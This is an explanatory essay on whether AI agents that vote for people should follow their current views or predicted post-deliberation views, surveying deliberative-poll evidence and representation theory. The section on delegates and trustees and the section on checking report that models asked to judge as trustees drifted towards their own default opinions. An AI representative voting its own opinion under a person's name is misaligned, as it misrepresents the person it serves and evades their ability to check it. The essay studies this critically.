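# Should an AI Representative Act on the Views People Hold Now or the Views They Would Reach After Deliberation?

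## What an AI representative is and which views it could follow

An AI representative is an AI agent that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of one person, the represented person. It may state that person's opinion, rank proposals or cast a vote, usually while the person is doing something else. The decision might be how a tenants' committee responds to a rent increase, what rules an online community adopts or, in the more ambitious proposals, whether a national law passes.

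Deliberation means weighing balanced information and other people's reasons before judging an issue. People who do this often change their minds, so the view a person holds today and the view they would hold after deliberation can lead to opposite votes. An agent with one vote to cast has to follow one view or the other.

### How an AI representative works

Maria, for example, supports a ban on social media for children under 15. There will soon be a public vote on the ban, and each person's AI representative will cast one ballot.

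Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built Habermolt, a public platform, and describe in *HABERMOLT* how its agents work. Maria's agent can follow the same steps. It first interviews Maria about what she thinks and writes whatever it judges worth keeping into a memory, a text document that it carries from one decision to the next. When a new decision opens, the agent checks whether the memory contains enough for it to speak for her on that topic. Maria can also send it into a particular decision, in which case it interviews her on the subject first. It then writes a short opinion in her name. If the group wants a shared statement, the agents can draft candidates, every agent ranks the whole list, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings. Maria's decision is a choice between yes and no, so a simple vote replaces the ranking. Finally the agent reports back, and Maria can edit or withdraw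 what it said for her, or correct the memory behind it.

These steps leave the agent a good deal of discretion. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's plainer July 2026 account of the project, uses a deliberation on this ban as its example. A parent leans towards the ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but leans against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent chooses which question to ask and how to read a vague answer.

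An AI representative differs from an AI mediator, which helps people who are present to deliberate but doesn't stand in for any of them. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a mediator. Participants write down their opinions, the system drafts a group statement, and the participants criticise the draft. They still have to turn up, read and write, whereas Maria's agent spares her that work.

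The other related system is the digital twin, a model built from data about a person to predict what that person would say or do. Several start-ups sell twins of whole populations as forecasting tools. The people whose data went into a twin usually cannot see what it predicts about them or correct it. An AI representative may well include a twin, since it must sometimes guess what Maria would say about a matter she has never mentioned, but Maria can open the record and change it. Owning an agent does not by itself give her this control. Low and Duys point out that on Moltbook, a social network where people's AI agents post and comment, nothing ties an agent's posts to what its owner thinks.

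### From augmented democracy to working systems

The idea of one software representative per citizen goes back at least to January 2018, when friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago de Chile, worried about the future of democracy, asked César Hidalgo for creative ideas. Hidalgo, who then led a research group at MIT, proposed "augmented democracy". Soon afterwards, in his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he argued that direct democracy fails because people lack the attention for it. The US House of Representatives, for example, considered more than 6,000 bills in a single two-year term. He said software agents could read every bill, which would allow a senate with as many senators as citizens. Each citizen could leave the agent on autopilot, have it ask before every decision, or choose a setting in between.

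In *Augmented Democracy*, a long set of questions and answers about the talk, Hidalgo explained how the twins would work. A person's twin would use questionnaires, reading habits and other data, along with the text of a bill, to predict how that person would vote. Hidalgo wanted the first trials to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the technology of the time was not ready for competent twins. Low and Duys write that every version of the idea since 2018 has left people unable to correct their twin. That is unfair to the original plan, which would let users correct a wrong prediction, withdraw their data and switch to a different algorithm whenever they liked.

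Large language models made the prediction step practical. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used volunteers' choices between random pairs of 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models did better than predictions based on the assumption that people on the left or right always prefer their own candidate's proposals. The choices they predicted were those the volunteers made at the time, with no study or discussion beforehand.

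By October 2025 the proposal had reached a wider public. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that would vote without consulting its owner when past behaviour makes the owner's position clear, and would ask questions when it does not. The excerpt also identifies a problem for any such proxy, which is that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than holding them ready-made for an AI to discern.

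The working systems are small and incomplete. Habermolt, which its builders describe as the first public platform where agents deliberate for people, had 159 agents when they wrote about it in May 2026. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends digital twins from citizens to political parties and tests how attackers could manipulate AI-mediated deliberation. It presents the results as building blocks for an architecture that is not yet complete.

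### Three kinds of view and three options

Maria's current view is what she would say or choose now, without further deliberation. She would say yes to the ban. (As the interview example shows, even this can depend on how the agent puts the question.)

Maria's considered view is the one she reaches, or would reach, after a specified deliberation. She might reach one conclusion after a weekend with a balanced briefing, a mixed discussion group and experts to question, and a different one after an evening alone with the same briefing. The improvements in information, time and reasoning that define a considered view are called its idealisation, and Maria may have a different considered view for each reasonable idealisation.

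Nobody can observe people's considered views unless those people actually deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the best-known way to arrange this, the deliberative poll, in *Nation in a Room*. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants briefing materials on the competing arguments, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then ask them the same questions again. The second set of answers records only those participants' considered views at that time.

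A predicted considered view is an estimate of the considered view a person would reach, made without the person deliberating. Suppose the agent's memory records that Maria dislikes state interference in family life and has never thought about how a ban would check anyone's age. The agent estimates from this that, after a weekend of study and discussion, she would more likely than not oppose the ban. The estimate could be wrong. It could also be right about that weekend even though another, equally fair deliberation would have led her to support the ban.

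What should the agent do with its ballot?

The agent could follow Maria's current view and vote for the ban. She would recognise the vote as hers if she checked it the same day. A problem may arise later if her opinion changes and the agent keeps repeating the old one. This is an example of freezing, in which a person's views, or the views an agent expresses for them, stay fixed because an AI acts in their place.

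The agent could follow the view it predicts Maria would reach after deliberation and vote against the ban, although she would have said yes to it that morning. She spends no time on the question, and she may first learn from the agent's report that her vote went against the ban.

Or the agent could help Maria reach a considered view of her own. Before the vote, it gives her a balanced briefing with the best reasons on each side, and perhaps finds her a place in a discussion with people who disagree. Then it asks her again and votes as she answers, even if the answer is still yes. This takes Maria a weekend, and Hidalgo wanted agents because people have too little time for this kind of work. If she declines, the agent must follow her current view, follow its prediction of her considered view, or abstain.

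Both of these courses involve prediction. An agent that follows Maria's current views has to predict them when she has never addressed a question, and that is the task Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo gave their models. Maria can check a prediction of her current view in a few seconds, but to check a prediction of her considered view, she would have to do the deliberating that the prediction was supposed to spare her.

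### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar question, whether human representatives should be delegates, who do what the people they represent want, or trustees, who use their own judgement of what is best for those people. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still frames this debate, called it the mandate-independence controversy.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. A colleague had told the voters that their instructions should bind their member of Parliament. Burke answered that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. He said that lawmaking was a matter of reason and asked "what sort of reason is that, in which the determination precedes the discussion". Voters who issued binding instructions would be deciding some three hundred miles away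 from the people who heard the arguments. Burke also held that a member of Parliament serves the whole nation and should not act on Bristol's interest or hasty opinion when it conflicts with the general good.

James Madison fits the delegate position badly, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* names him as the thinker most strongly associated with it. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), he wrote that representation serves to "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a small elected group, whose conclusions may be closer to the public good than what the people would say for themselves. Such representatives do more than repeat their constituents' views. Madison added that the opposite can happen, when scheming representatives win office and then betray the people who elected them.

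An agent that follows Maria's current view is roughly a delegate. One that follows her predicted considered view can vote differently from a trustee, although both may vote against what Maria says now. Suppose that after her weekend Maria would oppose the ban because she thinks such decisions belong to families, while the agent, having read the research, judges that a ban would be good for her and her children. As a trustee, the agent would vote for the ban. If it followed her predicted considered view, it would vote against the ban, whatever its own opinion of the policy. The prediction is meant to identify what Maria would conclude rather than what is best for her, so it is wrong if she would in fact conclude something else.

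*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the old distinction to language models and shows by experiment why it matters in practice. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary American voters. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each would vote. In one version of the trustee condition, the model scored from 0 to 100 how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the voter in each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied the score for period *t* (counted from 0 to 5) by α^*t*, with α between 0 and 1, added up the results for each vote, and took the vote with the higher total. The closer α is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

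On policies where experts disagree, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old. The voters were fictional and couldn't be asked again after deliberating, so the study doesn't measure how well a model would predict considered views. But it does show that an agent meant to predict Maria's views could slip into judging for her and vote for the model's own opinion under her name.

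Fulay and colleagues classify "extrapolated volition" as a trustee approach. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow the values people would hold if they knew more and had longer to think. In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin instead distinguishes three roles for a legislator: following constituents' wishes, doing what the legislator thinks best, and representing the views constituents would hold if they were well informed. He illustrates the third with a politician whose voters want to cut foreign aid but wrongly believe it is one of the largest items in the budget. Fishkin reads Burke as appealing to this third role too, but in his remarks on instructions, Burke relied on his own judgement and conscience and did not predict that Bristol's voters would come to agree with him.

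The terms "delegate" and "trustee" each combine several distinctions. Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) separates three: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to sanctions. Each has two options, which gives eight types of representative instead of the original two. An agent that acts on Maria's predicted considered view aims at what she would want and relies on her judgement, though she has not yet made it. Whether the agent responds to her is a separate question that depends on whether she can correct or dismiss it.

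### Mirrors and filters

*Virtual Democratic Possibilities* (Fishkin, 2000) contrasts two ways institutions can express public opinion, as a mirror or as a filter, and traces them to the dispute over the American constitution. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the constitution, wanted representatives to mirror the people and their actual opinions as closely as possible. Madison and his allies wanted a filter, a small body whose discussions would refine those opinions. Polls and referendums are mirrors because they show what people actually think, though usually about matters they have paid little attention to. A filter shows views that most people do not in fact hold but would hold under better conditions.

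This distinction fits Maria's case better than the one between delegate and trustee, because it concerns the state of her opinion and not the representative's own judgement. An agent that votes on her current view acts as a mirror. One that votes on her predicted considered view resembles a filter, except that it can predict that view without anyone having discussed the ban. In Madison's Senate the senators deliberate, and in a deliberative poll a few hundred citizens do, and their conclusions stand for everyone else's. A filter also produces a public judgement, so a deliberative poll can show that an informed public would reject the ban without showing whether Maria would be in the majority.

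Helping Maria deliberate fits neither image, because it changes the opinion that a mirror would then reflect. Fishkin considered this possibility. He wrote that the only way to avoid choosing between actual and thoughtful opinion would be to create informed and attentive opinion shared by the whole public, which he thought nearly utopian under most conditions.

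## How deliberation changes people's views

Much of the evidence that deliberation changes people's views comes from deliberative polls, which researchers have run since 1994. Participants answer a questionnaire before and after they are briefed on an issue and discuss it, and researchers compare the answers to see whose views changed and by how much. Where possible, the organisers also survey a control group that answers both questionnaires but receives no briefing and joins no discussion. If the control group's answers also change, the event can't explain all of the change among participants.

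The organisers try to avoid pushing people in one direction. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing materials. The organisers assign participants to small groups at random, and a trained moderator brings up the arguments on each side without hinting at a view. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who also disagree with one another. The groups don't vote, even by a show of hands, and don't have to reach agreement. Participants give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire, so someone can leave with an opinion that everyone else in the group rejected.

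### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with a control group of 844. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

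The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme score, with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. After the weekend the parties' average scores were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant on 19, and on 20 when the researchers set it against the change among controls. (Both counts include one proposal, on a Pacific trade agreement, where the narrowing was not significant but the parties ended up on the same side.)

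| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
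| Rejoin the Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Some of these are very large changes for one weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21%. In all six rows, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap changed because one moved further than the other.

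People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen in any second survey, since they couldn't move outwards, but the movement was still significant on all 26 when compared with the controls. Democrats also rated Republicans 13 points more warmly on a thermometer scale, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points more warmly, while the controls' ratings hardly changed.

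In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and controls again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after that November's presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single liberal-to-conservative score. Over the weekend, participants had moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. Ten months later, their views had moved much of the way back, and no clear difference from the controls remained.

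Other effects lasted. Participants followed the election campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. They were also better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, which the weekend had not covered. The two groups differed most in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 points among controls.

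This result is strange because votes are usually harder to shift than opinions on policy, and here the opinions had mostly shifted back. The researchers found little sign that the two groups had differed from the start, or that different kinds of people had dropped out of each. They think the weekend produced a "civic awakening" that changed how people followed the campaign. But their estimates account for only a little of the gap. They estimate that the weekend's opinion changes raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 points among people with middling views. A 2-point rise could widen Biden's lead by at most about 4 points, and his lead among participants was 24 points wider.

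Fishkin and colleagues think a deliberative poll still works as a public consultation even if the changes in opinion fade, because the aim is to learn what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. The fading is more of a problem for an agent acting for one person. If Maria opposed the social media ban on the Sunday afternoon but supported it again by July, after ten months with her usual friends and news, an agent told to follow her considered view would need to know whether her Sunday view still counted.

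### Changes in the average and changes in individuals

An average can hide changes in individuals' views. If three people in Maria's discussion group switch from yes to no and three others switch from no to yes, the vote comes out the same even though six people have changed their minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues use "gross change" for the movement of individuals and "net change" for what is left after opposite moves cancel out.

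In Denmark's 2000 deliberative poll on joining the euro, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. The share on neither side fell from 18% to 1%. At least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once during the event, which a comparison of the first and last totals would not show.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (the Greek letter tau), measures one kind of individual change, which is whether people have changed places relative to one another. To calculate it, take every possible pair of people in the group. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the same person has the higher score before and after, and *D* the number in which the order has reversed. Leaving ties aside,

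τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

τ is 1 if no pair has reversed, −1 if every pair has, and about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion and 5, 4 and 6 after it. Their average stays at 5, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from six points to two. Ana moves from below Ben to above him, while Chloe stays above both, so one of the three pairs reverses and two keep their order. Kendall's τ is therefore (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3.

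If they had moved to 4, 5 and 6 instead, the group would have ended with the same three scores, and a poll that reported only the totals would look identical. But their ranking would not have changed, so τ would be 1. An agent given only the group's conclusion could not tell which of these had happened or whether Ana now liked the proposal more than Ben did.

If everybody's score rises by three points, τ stays at 1, so it would miss much of what happened in Dallas. It also falls when people answer carelessly, so a low τ doesn't prove that anyone has thought hard.

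### The Meta Community Forums

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, calculated τ for two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 forum, on bullying and harassment in the Metaverse, had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls in 32 countries and asked 71 opinion questions. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls in four countries and asked 44 questions. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or serve as controls. Deliberators met in video groups of about 5 to 12 for up to four sessions, where software queued the speakers and gave each one 45 seconds at a time.

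Deliberators changed places more than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and on 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93%).

| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs of people who changed order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
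| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |

The second row follows from the first, because the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. It makes the effect look much smaller. Deliberation reshuffled opinions on nearly every question, but on a typical question it reversed only about three more pairs in every hundred than were reversed among the controls. About a third of the controls' pairs reversed without any briefing or discussion.

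Some of this must be noise. Many people give the same answer on an eleven-point scale, and Goyal and colleagues break such ties with a small random number, so a one-point change in one person's answer can change how two people are ordered. Some of the controls may also have reconsidered their views after the first survey. Either way, the low figures for controls suggest that current views may be unstable. Few people in 2022 can have had settled opinions about moderators in the Metaverse, and someone whose agent acted on their answer one day might have answered differently a few weeks later.

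The researchers measured disagreement by the variance of the answers, and the results were mixed. In the control group, variance fell on almost every question simply because people were asked twice. Among deliberators in 2022, it fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, and the typical fall was smaller than in the control group. In 2023, it fell among deliberators on 40 of 44 questions, and by more than in the control group. In both years, people with extreme scores moderated their views slightly more if they had deliberated.

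These measures leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among deliberators and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Deliberation therefore led some participants to form an opinion when they had none before.

### What causes the change

Maria's agent could send her a briefing in seconds, but a discussion with people who disagree takes time and organisation. It therefore matters whether the information or the discussion changes people's views.

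Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury of twelve people on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors heard witnesses in an information phase, then formally discussed the issue with the aim of reaching a joint conclusion. They answered a survey at the start, after the witnesses and at the end, and their attitudes changed far more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer put much of this down to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads. But the information phase wasn't solitary study, since jurors questioned the witnesses, talked informally, and knew that they would soon have to defend a position to the others.

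The same pattern appeared in three Scottish juries on wind farms, with 47 members in total. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, measured support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12. Average support fell from 2.6 to −0.5 during the day of evidence, stayed there over the two or three weeks before the second meeting, and fell to −1.3 during the formal deliberation. Views in all these juries may have changed most during the evidence phase because it came first, when people had the most room to change their minds. Goodin and Niemeyer reject that explanation for their own case, because the changes were not proportional to the time spent on each phase.

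The three Scottish juries followed the same procedure but reached very different results. In Aberfeldy, which already had a large wind farm nearby, average support fell from 4.3 to 2.3. In Helensburgh, where a developer was planning one, it fell from 0.4 to −8.2. The juries were small and had different members, so the wind farms may not explain the difference. Still, what Maria would conclude after a citizens' jury may depend on which jury she joined.

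Discussion appears to matter more in experiments. Farrar and colleagues ran one within a 2002 deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, which covered expanding the local airport and sharing property-tax revenue between towns. Half of the 132 participants in the experiment discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first, and everyone answered the questionnaire again before switching topics. All had received the same briefing at home, so a difference between the groups at the midpoint would come from what they did on site.

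On tax revenue, people who had just discussed the subject moved 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from local control, while those who had discussed the airport hardly moved. On the airport, both halves shifted somewhat and the difference between them was not significant. Farrar and colleagues suggest this is because people had already thought about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and seven on revenue sharing. If that explanation is right, a weekend of deliberation would change Maria's view of an obscure point of local finance more than her view of a ban that has been in the news for months. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of talking from the effect of information, because the on-site sessions included expert panels as well as small-group discussions.

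*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating the effect of discussion from the effect of studying the material. The study recruited 402 constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform in 2017. One group discussed it online by text, another worked alone through the same videos and trade-offs, and a control group had access to the material but could skip it. On questions about whether they had learned, understood the other side better or changed their minds, people in the discussion scored 9 percentage points higher than controls, and people who worked alone scored 5 points higher. On a factual quiz, the gains over controls were 4 points after discussion and 7 after working alone, though the difference between those gains could be chance.

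These studies suggest that a good briefing can change people's views without formal discussion, at least if they take it seriously, and that discussion often adds to the effect, by an amount that varies with the issue. It is less clear that briefings work when people are not required to read them. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

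The content of the discussion seems to matter too. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts of 116 group meetings from a third event, on political, climate and economic reform in the United States. They used GPT-4 models to score 6,232 statements for how far each supported the proposal, whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it added anything new. Groups in which people spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further towards it. A one-point difference in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a difference of 1.6 points on the eleven-point opinion scale. The link was stronger where speakers gave examples, but novelty made no clear difference. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, the associated difference was still 1.2 points.

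Goyal and colleagues read this as a sign that well-argued statements persuade people. This is plausible, but the event had no control group, and nobody assigned arguments to groups at random. Members might have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in line with their new views. They might also have gone along with the mood of the group, which would produce much the same pattern. An anecdote can also persuade people without being a good reason.

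### When discussion makes groups more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further in that direction, which he calls the law of group polarisation. If ten parents who all mildly favour the social media ban talk about it for an evening, most of the arguments they hear will be for the ban, because those are the ones they know. They will also compare themselves with one another, and nobody will want to seem less worried about children than the rest. By the end they may all favour the ban strongly. Fishkin and colleagues call these two causes an unbalanced pool of arguments and a social comparison effect, and say that mixed groups, balanced briefings and confidential questionnaires ought to weaken both.

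*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022. Of these, 31 found that deliberation reduced polarisation and 29 found that it increased it. The mixed results partly reflect how loosely the studies use both terms. "Deliberation" covers everything from citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends to classroom talks of under an hour. "Polarisation" sometimes means that a whole group moves towards one extreme, as the ten parents did, and sometimes that two camps move apart.

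The design of a discussion appears to make a large difference to whether it reduces polarisation. Polarisation fell in 55% of studies of mixed groups and rose in 26%, whereas it fell in 27% of the 11 studies of like-minded groups alone and rose in 64%. It fell in 52% of studies with a facilitator and rose in 24%, compared with 16% and 56% of studies without one.

These are counts of studies, so a small effect counts as much as a large one. The features also tend to occur together, since political scientists favour facilitated, mixed groups and psychologists often study short discussions without these features. Researchers in each discipline mostly find what their theories predict, and Caluwaerts and colleagues acknowledge that journals may prefer such results. They add that a facilitator might lower polarisation just by conveying what the researchers hope to see. Even so, the pattern fits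 Sunstein's explanation. If Maria discussed an issue with nine people who agree with her, it would be rash to treat what she said afterwards as her considered view.

### Is a changed view a better one?

A participant could give a different answer after deliberating because she had learned something, because a confident speaker had worn her down, or because she was tired and ticked a different box. All three would look the same in the data. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) say in *Deliberative Distortions?* that deliberation should move people's attitudes towards those they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so researchers can't directly measure whether a participant has moved closer to them.

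Researchers can measure knowledge, and there is fairly good evidence that deliberation increases it. In New Haven, participants' average share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 37% to 59%. By the midpoint, those who had discussed revenue sharing had gained 40 points on questions about it, while those who had discussed the airport had gained 6 points on the same questions. The Danish participants learned more than the general public did from the referendum campaign, including about arguments they disagreed with, and Involve reports that they still had this knowledge three months later.

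It is less certain that the knowledge people gain is what changes their opinions. Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, the people who knew the most at the end tended to have changed their views the most. But Thompson and colleagues cite research on deliberative polls that found no effect of learning on opinion change. In the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, people who discussed immigration reported changing their views more than people who worked alone, although they had learned no more facts.

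Fishkin and colleagues found that policy views predicted the 2020 vote more strongly among the Dallas participants than among the controls, and most strongly when they used the views people held ten months after the event. This suggests that participants had become better at choosing a candidate who agreed with them, but it doesn't show whether their policy views had improved.

The New Haven researchers also looked at whether people's preferences became more coherent as a group. Suppose a third of voters rank three options in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest *z*, *x*, *y*. Two-thirds then prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds *y* to *z*, and two-thirds *z* to *x*, so each option loses to another and the result depends on which pair comes to a vote. This can't happen if the options lie along a line, such as from no revenue sharing to compulsory sharing, and each voter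 likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one such line rose from 52% to 80% on revenue sharing and from 77% to 81% on the airport.

A shared ordering of the options helps anyone who has to count the votes. But as Farrar and colleagues recognise, people may reach one by working out how the options relate to one another, or simply by picking up the ordering that politicians and experts already use.

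## The case for acting on the views people hold now

Maria supports the social media ban, so her agent votes for it. People who defend this rule argue that her opinion belongs to her, and that nobody has the authority to swap it for one she might have held instead. They don't have to show that her opinion is wise.

### Checking, standing and consent

Maria can tell at once whether an agent has reported her current view correctly, and AI Frontiers describes how a proxy could build on this. The proxy guesses its owner's answer to a new question and checks the guess with her. From each correction, the proxy learns how often to consult her, and she learns how far to rely on it. Low and Duys tried something similar on Habermolt, with an email that highlighted the position the agent expected its user to disagree with most.

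A prediction of Maria's considered view is much harder to challenge. If the agent votes no and she objects, anyone defending the vote can say that she would agree if she had thought about it. They could say the same if the agent had misread her interview, the model was biased, or a developer wanted the ban to fail. When Fulay and colleagues told models to act as trustees with a long view, the models' votes drifted towards their default opinions. Maria could spot that kind of drift in an agent that was supposed to repeat her current views, but she would struggle to spot it if the agent was supposed to predict what she would think after deliberation.

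People are imperfect at checking whether an AI agent represents them well. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) let people delegate to an agent that had learned from their choices or to one that relied on preferences they had stated in words. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent with stated preferences believed, on average, that it matched them better, when it actually matched them worse. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), which had people help develop agents for home energy decisions, warns in its subtitle that participation may drive overtrust. Many users also never come back to check. But it is easier to notice that an agent voted no when you wanted yes than to judge how often it matches you overall.

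The argument from equal standing doesn't depend on checking. Elections don't test voters on the issues, and a person who has read nothing about the ban has the same single vote as a professor of child psychology. If an agent replaced current views with predicted considered views, everyone would still have one vote, but the agent would change some people's votes more than others'. The professor would probably keep hers, since another weekend of study would do little to change her view. The agent would be more likely to change the vote of a night-shift worker who has never had a free weekend to think about the ban.

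Predicting that a person will agree is also different from having their consent. An estate agent may correctly predict from long experience that a client will want a certain flat after a second viewing, but still can't sign the contract for the client today. In the same way, Maria has not agreed to oppose the ban just because she would oppose it after a weekend of discussion. Low and Duys acknowledge a similar worry about their own project, that an agent can know a person's preferences without having a mandate to act on them.

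### Lafont's argument against shortcuts

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the fullest case against letting considered views govern people who don't hold them. Her target is the mini-public, such as a deliberative poll or citizens' assembly, in which a small group of randomly selected citizens deliberates on behalf of everyone else. Some theorists want mini-publics to make binding decisions, or want voters to follow their recommendations in referendums.

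Suppose a mini-public votes 60% to 40% against the ban. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) considers two possible reasons for Maria to accept the result and rejects both.

If deliberated views should take priority because people who have studied an issue make better decisions, it is unclear why the group that deliberates should resemble the public. A panel of experts, or a group that included some foreigners, might decide better still. The argument then supports rule by whoever decides best, and it raises the question of why the uninformed public should vote in elections at all. Slater (2025) makes a related point in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, writing that the case for single-issue legislatures, if it succeeded, could be extended to decisions made with advanced AI.

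Nor can Maria trust the members just because they are ordinary people like her, since the 40% who disagreed are ordinary people too. They heard the same evidence and thought about it for just as long, and Maria can't tell which side she would have joined. Lafont compares this to trusting both Oxfam and the Chamber of Commerce on poverty relief when they recommend opposite policies. The members also resembled the public only when they arrived. The exercise was meant to change their opinions, and once it has done so, they no longer speak for the people who stayed at home. For Lafont, the question is whether the people should rule as they actually are or as they would be if everybody had deliberated.

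Lafont also thinks such shortcuts are fragile. The philosopher Philip Pettit had proposed that an appointed commission, partly representative of the public, should oversee criminal sentencing so that politicians couldn't exploit anger after a terrible crime. Lafont replies that the public would remain just as easy to stir up, because nobody had persuaded it of anything. By contrast, she thinks no campaign could bring back the death penalty in Europe, because the great majority of people there have made up their minds against it. If a million agents defeated the social media ban while most of their owners still wanted it, the next politician to propose one would find a resentful majority ready to support it.

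### From a mini-public to a prediction about one person

Lafont wrote about groups of citizens, and a prediction about Maria differs from a group's verdict in a way that matters to her argument. Her main objection to binding mini-publics is that they demand "blind deference". Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines this as deferring to an agent without any reason to expect it to decide as you would if you had thought it through with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

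A good prediction about Maria would escape this charge. She can't tell from the mini-public's 60% which side she would have joined, but that is what the agent predicts. If the agent had a record of predicting this accurately, she would have a reason to expect its vote to match her own informed choice. Lafont says that a person who knows nothing about an issue is still not deferring blindly as long as she has some reason to expect that match. Lafont therefore condemns mini-publics by the standard of the person's considered view, so it would be odd to count her as a simple defender of current views.

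Other parts of Lafont's argument do carry over. She argues that taking ownership of a decision means fitting it in with everything else you believe. In her example, someone might think editing the genes of human embryos is permissible because it is harmless, because its benefits outweigh its risks, or because utilitarianism is true, and each reason commits them to different conclusions on other questions. A person who knows only the verdict can't tell which of her other beliefs have to change, and nobody else can work that out for her. If the agent votes against the ban on Maria's behalf, she still has all her old reasons for supporting it. The agent could send her the reasons it expects would convince her, but she would then have to deliberate about them herself.

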